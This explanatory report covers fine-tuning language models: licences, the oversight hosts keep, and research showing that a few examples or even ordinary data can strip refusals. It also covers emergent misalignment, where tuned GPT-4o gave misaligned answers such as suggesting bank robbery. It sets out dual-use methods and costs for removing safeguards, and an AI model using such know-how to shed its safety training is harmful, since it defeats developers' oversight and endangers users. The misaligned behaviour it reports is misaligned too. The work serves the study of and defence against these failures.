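The most permissive licences put almost no limits on fine-tuning. Nebius, a cloud company that tunes open models, lists the MIT licence for DeepSeek's models and Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, gpt-oss and the Qwen models it offers. Both licences let people modify a model, sell it and publish the modified version. They mainly require people who pass it on to keep the licence text and copyright notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Neither licence restricts what the model is used for, so a developer can't claim a breach because someone tuned its model to write scams.

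Other developers set conditions on how their models are used. Meta releases Llama under its own licence, which includes an acceptable use policy and lets Meta end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms. Terms for Kimi, GLM and Mistral models can differ between releases, so users have to check the licence of the exact model they plan to tune.

Inkling came out under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also binds anyone who downloads the weights, and it covers modified versions. The policy bans uses such as biological weapons and malicious code, but it could also affect ordinary businesses. It forbids using the model for automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including decisions about lending, employment and insurance, so a bank could not let a tuned Inkling reject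 loan applications by itself.

The policy also forbids removing the model's safeguards in order to do something the policy prohibits. On a natural reading, a researcher who weakens the refusals only to study the effect isn't in breach. How the policy fits with the licence is less clear, because the policy applies unless the company has "otherwise agreed in writing", and a user might argue that the Apache licence is such an agreement.

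Enforcement is harder still. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers punish violations by limiting a user's queries or banning the account. Those penalties don't work on someone who runs downloaded weights at home, because that person has no account and the developer doesn't see their prompts. Inkling's policy gives an address for reporting incidents but sets out no penalty. A developer that hears of a breach can demand that the user stop, end the licence if its terms allow that, or go to court, but it can't delete the user's copy.

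### What a host can do before the weights leave

A hosted service restores some of that control for as long as the customer depends on the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to review what customers do on Tinker, by hand or automatically, but doesn't commit it to doing so. The company can also remove a customer's data or outputs and immediately suspend a customer for breaking the rules. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a broader clause in which Together AI reserves the right to cut off access with or without cause or notice. Together last updated its terms on 19 May 2026, and the quoted clause may predate that update.

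These powers weaken once the customer has a copy of the weights. A host can still close the account, but the customer can keep running the tuned model elsewhere. If Thinking Machines Lab ends a customer's access for a breach, the customer loses the usual 30-day period for downloading stored work. Anyone who relies on a tuned model should download each useful checkpoint as soon as it is saved, along with the starting model.

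Downloading the weights also protects users if a host drops a model. Doubleword's page *Inkling* records that the company, which runs open models for customers, stopped serving the model on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after its release. Anyone with the weights could move to another host or rent machines. Hosting can also be a problem from the first day, since Together AI fine-tunes some models that it can't then run for the customer.

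Running a tuned open model can cost more than training it. Together no longer offers per-token pricing for adapters, so customers have to reserve hardware, although several adapters can share one copy of the starting model. Customers pay for reserved hardware even when it sits idle, so a company with little traffic may pay less for a tuned Gemini model, even with Google's 50% surcharge. A company with steady traffic is more likely to spend less with an open model.

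Hosts also see the training data. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train its own models on it, and Microsoft makes a similar promise for Foundry. But Tinker's standard terms forbid customers from uploading legally protected health or financial information. A hospital tuning a model on its discharge letters would need a separate agreement or have to do the training itself. Using its own machines rather than rented ones would keep the letters off a cloud company's hardware.

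### The three routes compared

| | Closed-weight service | Hosted service for open models | Self-run, on own or rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Those the vendor offers for that model: SFT, sometimes preference tuning or RFT | SFT at most hosts; DPO at Together; a user-written training program on Tinker | Any |
| Control | Data and a few settings | Data, more settings, and often a choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning | Everything, including the loss |
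| Cost | A charge for training, then a price per request, which may include a surcharge | A charge for training, then often reserved hardware | Hardware or rent, plus skilled staff |
| Permanence | Ends when the vendor retires the starting model | Lasts if the user can export the weights and does so | Lasts as long as the user keeps the files |
| Privacy | The vendor holds the training data and processes every request | The host holds the training data, and sees requests only while it runs the model | Data stays in-house on own machines; a cloud company stores it on rented ones |
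| Oversight | The vendor can check data, filter answers, monitor use and suspend accounts | The host can monitor and suspend until export; after that, only licence terms and the law apply | Licence terms and the law; a cloud company can also close an account |

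## How and why can a little fine-tuning remove a model's refusals?

Ten training examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals. In October 2023 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The model's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Other researchers soon found much the same in other models. Few now dispute that fine-tuning can undo safety training cheaply, but researchers agree less about why it does.

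### The first experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service and an open-weight model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, from its downloaded weights. They chose training data to represent three kinds of user. A user who openly wants a harmful model supplies harmful requests with harmful answers. A user who expects the vendor to screen the data supplies examples that contain nothing harmful but train the model to put obedience first. A user with no bad intent supplies ordinary instructions and answers, which the researchers took from Alpaca and Dolly, two public text datasets, and LLaVA-Instruct, a public dataset that includes images.

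The table gives the harmfulness rates before and after tuning. For the obedience data it gives the highest rate from several lengths of training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | Llama 2 7B Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
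| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each kind of data came with its own system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers kept each prompt the same before and after tuning, so the prompts can't explain the rise.

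For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten harmful examples had nearly the same effect as 100. Llama needed more than ten to reach 80%, but its ten-example run updated its weights only five times. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for the safety training that these runs undid. The test requests didn't overlap with the training data, so the tuned models hadn't simply memorised harmful answers. Both models kept their ordinary abilities, so their harmful answers were fluent and detailed.

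Ordinary data did less damage, but the rate still rose in all five cases. A company that tunes a model on such data has no reason to suspect a problem, which is why later researchers have studied this case closely (the next section covers their work).

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, reported a similar result a month later for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They fine-tuned it on 340 harmful examples. The original model gave harmful answers to four of 59 test requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned model to 56 (94.9%). Three of the original model's four were borderline, such as an email promoting payday loans. The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for preparing the data. The fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, from 82.0% to 81.3%.

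Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder requests, and the tuned GPT-4 at first refused six of them. OpenAI added filters after the researchers disclosed their results, but the researchers' training examples still passed OpenAI's checks when the paper was published.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed that a small adapter on a large open-weight model works just as well. They used one GPU and spent less than $200. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the tuned one refused five (0.6%). When they added 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from their training data, the tuned model refused 1.9% of the combined set. The model's MMLU score was 0.62 before tuning and 0.63 after. They did not release the weights, the dataset or the exact method.

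These three studies measured different things, so their figures can't be used to rank the models. Zhan and colleagues counted both partly and fully harmful answers, while Qi and colleagues counted only full compliance. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so their measure doesn't separate vague or useless answers from dangerous ones. Still, the changes within each study are far too large for quirks of measurement to explain.

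### What holds for newer models

All of these models are old now, and nobody can repeat the two closed-weight experiments after OpenAI's October 2026 shutdown of tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models.

There are few published results for current closed-weight models, and measurements of refusals before and after tuning are especially scarce for the newest ones that customers can tune, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fine-tuning can probably weaken their safety training too, because that training also consists of adjustments to the weights. But vendors have had three years to improve their checks on customers' data and on tuned models, so the 2023 rates are a poor guide to what a customer could achieve through a service today.

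The evidence on open-weight models is better. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that further training could still remove the safety training of recent open-weight models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests with only 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Updating all the weights raised the harmfulness rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. When the Llama model was first trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, it started at 0%, but the same 100 ordinary examples still raised its rate to 59.6%.

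Both models date from 2024 and are fairly small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models behave the same way. Recent papers sometimes study older models, and much of the detailed evidence on why refusals fail comes from models even older than these two.

### Why the opening words matter

Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

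$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. Suppose a pretrained model gives a harmful opening a hypothetical probability of 0.5 and the rest of the answer 0.2, for a product of 0.1. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0002. Because the second number is still 0.2, anything that restores the first to 0.5 makes the harmful answer as likely as it was before safety training.

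Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, think that much safety training works this way, and call it shallow. (Several of them also worked on the 2023 study.) Their explanation is plausible. People who write example refusals start with the refusal, rather than writing two harmful sentences and then refusing, so the examples don't teach the model to recover from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because it scores only what the model writes. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

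The tested models relied on stock openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests, and an early Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. When the researchers started each answer from the pretrained version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that text after such an apology seldom fulfils the request, so safety training only had to teach it to begin with the apology.

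The reverse test gave a consistent result. When the researchers began the safety-trained Llama model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

They also compared safety-trained and pretrained models token by token, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token $v$, it is

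$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. If there were only two possible tokens, and the safety-trained model started a refusal with probability 0.99 and the pretrained model with probability 0.10, the divergence would be about 2.2. In a set of harmful answers, the researchers found high divergence over the first few tokens and much lower divergence after that. Deep inside a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same words as the pretrained one.

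This explains why fine-tuning on harmful examples works so fast. When a training example complies with a harmful request, the safety-trained model might give the answer's first token a probability of only 0.01, because it usually refuses such requests, and give a later, easily predicted token 0.9. Training changes the weights according to the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to the model's score for the correct token has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for the first token and 0.10 for the later one. Training therefore pushes hardest on the model's predictions of the opening words, which are what this kind of safety training mainly changed.

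Qi, Panda and colleagues observed the same pattern when they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Loss and gradient were largest at the first few token positions, where the tuned model also differed most from the original. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers changed the training loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens had to stay close to the safety-trained model's, while those of later tokens were only loosely limited. After training on the same harmful examples, the harmfulness rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. With the loose limit on every token, it was 86.2%, so the protection came from the strict limit on the first five tokens rather than from the new loss as such. A strict limit on every token kept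 the rate at 0.5%, but the model learned less from ordinary data. Performance fell modestly on writing database queries, more on summarising dialogues, and severely on school mathematics, where the model solved 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss.

The same idea may explain why fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no harmful requests in it, can also cause harm. Chat models learn to open helpful answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and assign it a high probability. Many training sets go straight to the answer, so the opening tokens have a large loss, and the large updates that follow may also disturb the opening words of refusals. When the researchers tuned the Llama model on a set of dialogue summaries, its harmfulness rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600. The explanation predicts that nearly all the damage would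 come early, as it did, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis, and the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Deeper safety training partly helps, as it should if shallow training is the problem. The researchers gave the Llama model extra practice at refusing after an answer had already begun badly, and it then lost less safety when they tuned it on ordinary data. Tuning it on harmful data still made it unsafe, although often with a lower harmfulness rate than the original model had, so the opening words can't be the only weak point.

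*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later repeated the token-by-token measurement with three models. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, standard DPO suppressed the text by 3.3 on the paper's scale, while a method that introduces the training examples in stages suppressed it by 9.0. The depth of safety training is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the training method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm becomes clearer in a model's internal state as a harmful answer goes on, at least when researchers read that state at the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The shallowness thus seems to lie in how models respond to harmful requests, not in whether they can recognise them.

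Most of this evidence comes from models that refuse in set phrases. The first five tokens may matter less in models with OpenAI's safe-completion training, or in models that reason before they answer. Someone would have to repeat the tests on those models to find out.

### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in Llama 2 Chat for its effect on refusals and, separately, for its effect on ordinary tasks. They picked out the weights, about 3% of the total, that mattered for refusals but not much for anything else. Setting these weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from zero to over 90%.

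The researchers describe the effect on general ability as mild. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. That may understate the damage. Three of the tests offer two choices and three offer about four, so random guessing would score around 0.375, and a model that drops from 0.58 to 0.5 has lost more than a third of its margin over chance. The researchers also tried subtracting a low-rank matrix instead of deleting single weights. This is the same kind of small change that a LoRA adapter makes. The model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests under ordinary prompting, and its accuracy stayed at 0.58.

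Fine-tuning may remove refusals by overwriting the few weights that refusals depend on. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing those weights, so that training couldn't change them, and then fine-tuning the model on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
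|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped with ten fine-tuning examples but did very little with 50 or 100, even when two-thirds of the model was frozen. The simple explanation must therefore be wrong or badly incomplete. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism, which can stay intact but no longer have an effect.

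Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a more flexible version. They think in terms of directions, meaning combinations of changes to many weights at once. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the loss of a safety behaviour is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's probabilities react to a change in each direction. Suppose that $F$ is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 costs 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second. Springer and colleagues argue that safety depends on a small number of directions of the first sort.

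Springer and colleagues argue that even training on mathematics can weaken refusals, because training doesn't follow a straight line. A random step in a space with billions of dimensions would hardly touch the few directions to which refusals are sensitive, and the first step of training may well avoid them too. But the curvature of the training loss then bends the path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, movement in those directions grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so at least with the fourth power of time. Doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by about 16.

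This would explain why fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens safety and why protecting a fixed set of weights fails. But it is a theorem about an idealised model. The main version assumes the starting model behaves perfectly on the safety task, and the scaling applies only early in training.

Guo and colleagues measured these quantities in Llama 3.1, and their results support the theory only in part. The single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, so safety was more concentrated, as the theory predicts. But extra safety training reduced the curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, whereas Springer and colleagues' theory requires the sensitive directions to be sharply curved before fine-tuning starts. The curvature rose again only after fine-tuning, by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2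 for science questions.

That rise in curvature may just be another sign that the model has stopped refusing, in which case it can't be the cause. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from the gradients on example refusals, which are tiny when the model is already likely to refuse and large when it isn't.

### Or does the model simply forget?

The oldest and most general explanation is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights in a neural network serve many purposes, so the updates that teach it something new can overwrite what it learned before. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this might explain why fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals. If so, a model loses its refusals in the same way it would lose any other skill that the new data doesn't include.

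The accounts differ in what they predict:

| | Shallow opening words | A small share of the weights | General forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other abilities | Mostly survive | Mostly survive | Decline too, unless the new data practises them |
| Timing | Most damage comes in the first few updates | No firm prediction | Damage builds up with more training |
| What should protect refusals | Holding the opening tokens steady | Freezing those weights | Changing the model less overall |
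| Recovery | Quick | Slow, if training has overwritten the weights | Slow |

The evidence suggests that general forgetting isn't why models stop refusing after fine-tuning on harmful data. The GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B experiments removed nearly all refusals but barely changed exam scores, which would have fallen if the models were losing skills across the board. Most of the damage also came within half a dozen updates, which is further evidence against general forgetting. Harmful examples also teach the model to comply, so forgetting isn't needed to explain the lost refusals.

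The results are less clear when the fine-tuning data is ordinary. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples cut Llama 3.1's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its margin over chance. Qwen2.5's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, yet its harmfulness rate still rose above 60%. That rise is hard to explain by forgetting alone, though forgetting could account for much of the Llama result.

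After the 100-example run, ten safety examples brought the harmfulness rate back to zero in both model families, and after a run of 5,000 examples, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harm and disrupts only the link between recognizing it and refusing. They may be right, but a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from a handful of examples, so the quick recovery is only suggestive evidence.

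Their second argument is weaker. Starting the tuned model's answers with an apology cut the harmfulness rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. They reason that the model's safety knowledge must have survived the tuning, since the apology contains none. But the pretrained Llama 2, which never had any safety training, did just as well when its answers started with an apology.

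A model processes text through a series of layers, and their best evidence comes from decoding the state after each layer as if it were the final output. In the tuned Llama model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, much as it had before tuning, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal was still there in some sense, which we wouldn't expect if the model had simply forgotten how to refuse.

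Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so copying its state comes close to copying the answer. The smaller effect of the same swap in earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

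The evidence conflicts on whether LoRA preserves safety better than full fine-tuning. It should if forgetting is the only cause of the lost refusals, because an adapter changes the model less. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), however, models that work with both images and text lost more safety with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on the same data. Guo and colleagues found the opposite. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1's harmfulness rate was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. Differences in the training data probably explain the conflict. The 2024 training set contained some harmful samples, and once the researchers removed them, the two methods gave similar results. An adapter can apparently learn very efficiently from a few harmful examples, while harmless ones shift the model's behavior less than they would in full fine-tuning.

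Longer training does cause forgetting. After full tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely above chance, which Guo and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. Its harmfulness rate was 71.2%, slightly lower than after 100 examples, so most of the damage to refusals came before the worst of the general decline. The two effects are easier to separate in the LoRA run on the same 5,000 examples, where the harmfulness rate rose to 44.8% but the MMLU score fell only to 65.3%. A model's refusals can therefore weaken gradually over thousands of harmless examples while it forgets very little else.

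## Can harmless or narrow training data weaken safety too?

Models fine-tuned on ordinary maths, code or medical data usually answer a larger share of harmful requests afterwards, although the increase ranges from a point or two to more than 40 percentage points. Training on a narrow task can also lead to bad behaviour well beyond that task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

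### Medicine, law, maths and code

In an early warning about specialised models, Cisco compared Llama 2 7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained further on biomedical, financial and legal text. Cisco gave each model 250 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 4. The specialised models scored above 1 on 26.4% to 27.6% of the prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. Cisco describes the tuned models as over 22 times more likely to give a harmful response, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 17. Cisco had an interest in a striking result, because it sells software for testing tuned models and recommends it in the post reporting these results.

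Later work with small adapters found much smaller changes. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters on public medical, legal and financial datasets and repeated each run with three random seeds. Before tuning, Gemma 2 2B failed to refuse 1.5% of 200 harmful requests. That rose to 11.8% after medical training, 4.3% after financial training and 2.2% after legal training. Llama 3.2 1B started at 8.5% and ended between 10.2% and 13.3%. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests before tuning, so tuning could not reduce its refusals.

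The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that legal training raised Llama's rate to 70.2%. But the scoring program searched for refusal phrases with a straight apostrophe, as in "can't", and the tuned model often used a curly one, so the program missed those refusals. The corrected rate was 10.2%.

Medical training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found lower safety in three families of medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) but consistently higher safety in a fourth, UltraMedical. Developers can apparently add medical skill without losing refusals, but only if they plan for it.

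Zhang and colleagues trained three models on school maths problems or on plain-language questions paired with database queries, and measured the harmfulness rate after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Model | Before | Maths, 5 passes | Maths, 20 passes | Code, 5 passes | Code, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
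| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

The code dataset was several times larger than the maths dataset, so each pass involved many more updates to the weights, and these results don't show that code is more dangerous than maths. Twenty passes is also a lot of training (Paramkusham used three). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found increases for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, even when the training task was to label film reviews as positive or negative.

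The rates in the table rise with every extra round of training, but this isn't a general rule. Fraser and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness fall slightly between one pass and five, while another group saw it generally increase with more passes.

### Are poor training settings to blame?

Much of the damage may come from poorly chosen training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, one of the ordinary datasets that Qi and colleagues had used. They varied the size of each update, the number of examples per update, and the number of passes through the data. The best settings cut the harmfulness rate from 15.96% with a standard set-up to 4.62%, and raised the score on a test of general helpfulness from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, better settings cut the harmfulness rate from 18.46% to 8.08%,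 but helpfulness fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

Kim and colleagues think that large, erratic updates push the weights out of a region where refusals work. When they added random noise to a model's weights, refusals failed at noise levels that left general ability mostly intact. A user can therefore run a training job that looks successful on the task without noticing that it has weakened refusals.

These results also fit the small changes that Paramkusham found, since a LoRA adapter limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. When Kim and colleagues used LoRA on Dolly, the rate was 3.72%. They lowered it to 2.70% by keeping a running average of the weights during training, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

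But other models remained more harmful even with better settings. The rate after tuning on Dolly fell from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, Llama's rate fell only from 57.50% to 48.85%. The comparison doesn't include the untuned models, so we can't tell from it how much of the remaining harm comes from fine-tuning. The carefully tuned Llama also scored lower than the ordinary run on harmless prompts from the same collection (74.76% versus 80.48%), so part of its apparent safety may be excess caution.

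The study's main test, AdvBench, is also rather easy, because its 520 harmful requests are blunt. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tuned the same Llama model on school maths, and its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose only from 0.19% to 0.26%. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests they wrote in four categories where tuned models tend to do badly, the rate rose from 2.75% to 11.00%.

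The choice of test may also explain why the two groups disagree about one kind of data. Kim and colleagues found almost no harm from Orca, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, with rates of 0% and 0.19%. Lyu and colleagues used OpenOrca, an open dataset of the same type, and measured 2.12% on AdvBench but 36.25% on DirectHarm4. DirectHarm4 overstates the average risk because they deliberately picked the worst categories for it. Still, a model that passes AdvBench after tuning may have stopped refusing many other harmful requests.

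Customers of a closed-weight service may not be able to choose all of these settings. For instance, Google's list doesn't include the number of examples per update.

### The effect of the prompt template

Lyu and colleagues identified another cause, the prompt template, which is the fixed text a developer puts around each user's question. A template can include a safety prompt, such as an instruction to be helpful but always safe. Developers normally use the same template during and after training, since a mismatch might hurt performance on the task. Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of using different templates during and after training.

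The table gives harmfulness rates on DirectHarm4. ChatDoctor is a dataset of medical conversations.

| Model and training data | No safety prompt at any stage: before and after tuning | Safety prompt at every stage: before and after tuning | Safety prompt added only after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, maths | 2.75% → 11.00% | 0% → 18.08% | 1.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | 27.25% → 22.75% | 0.75% → 27.00% | 4.50% |
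| Llama 2 7B Chat, ChatDoctor | 4.50% → 3.05% | 1.05% → 3.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, OpenOrca | 2.75% → 36.25% | 0.75% → 21.50% | 2.50% |

Training with the safety prompt largely destroyed its effect in three of the four cases. Presumably the model sees thousands of examples in which the prompt precedes a helpful answer, and learns to ignore it. If the developer leaves the prompt out of training and adds it later, most of the protection returns. The maths-tuned Llama still solved 30.0% of its test problems with the prompt added later, compared with 33.5% when it was present throughout.

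The same data can look disastrous or nearly harmless depending on a few lines of safety prompt. I don't think this explains away the damage, because OpenOrca raised Llama's rate thirteenfold when there was no safety prompt (first column of the table).

The safety prompt also protects less well against unfamiliar requests. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that start like a maths problem and end with a harmful request. With the safety prompt in place, the untuned Llama complied with none of them. The maths-tuned model, tested with the same safety prompt, complied with 5% if it had been trained without that prompt and 38% if it had been trained with it.

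The safety prompt's effect and the quick recovery that Guo and colleagues saw both suggest that refusals survive in some form. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly argues from the shape of the loss that task training moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it.

Researchers disagree about whether an ideal set-up would avoid the loss of safety altogether. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a trade-off with built-in limits, which depend partly on how similar the task data is to the safety data. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) calls the trade-off an artefact of training objectives that don't adapt to risk. The results on Dolly give some support to each view. Better settings improved both safety and helpfulness,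 so the ordinary run was far from any limit. But the model's lower score on harmless prompts hints that a limit exists.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different problem in *Emergent Misalignment* (*Nature* published a later version in January 2026). They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

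Their control datasets help narrow down the cause. A model tuned on secure code behaved normally. So did one tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't be responsible. The cause seems to be training examples in which the assistant harms a user who hasn't asked for anything harmful.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also showed that training data doesn't have to contain code to cause broad misalignment. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while none of the correct sets did.

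They got the same effect by training o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment grew as training went on, even though the model had no example answers to copy. Some of its written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

### Why would bad car advice lead to bank robbery?

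Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice would strengthen a malicious character, because strengthening it makes the bad advice more probable, and the model would then show that character's other habits too.

A toy calculation shows the logic. Treat the model as a mixture of an honest character and a malicious one, where the malicious one has weight $w$. If the malicious character would give a certain wrong answer with probability $p_m$ and the honest one with probability $p_h$, then Bayes' rule gives the new weight after an example of that answer:

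$$w' = \frac{w\,p_m}{w\,p_m + (1-w)\,p_h}$$

If $w = 0.01$, $p_m = 0.5$ and $p_h = 0.01$, one example raises the malicious weight to 0.34, and a second similar one raises it to 0.96. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, an honest character would supply it too, so $p_h$ is also 0.5 and the weight stays at 0.01, which matches the control experiment. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training adjusts weights in small steps and takes far more than two examples.

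The evidence for this account comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates that state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched its 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after training on wrong answers. They then tested 1,000 candidates by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's internal state while it generates text.

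Wang and colleagues call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. An increase in its activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, although the researchers had used many of the same models to find the feature. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

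Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining, though a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

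### Which models and data show it

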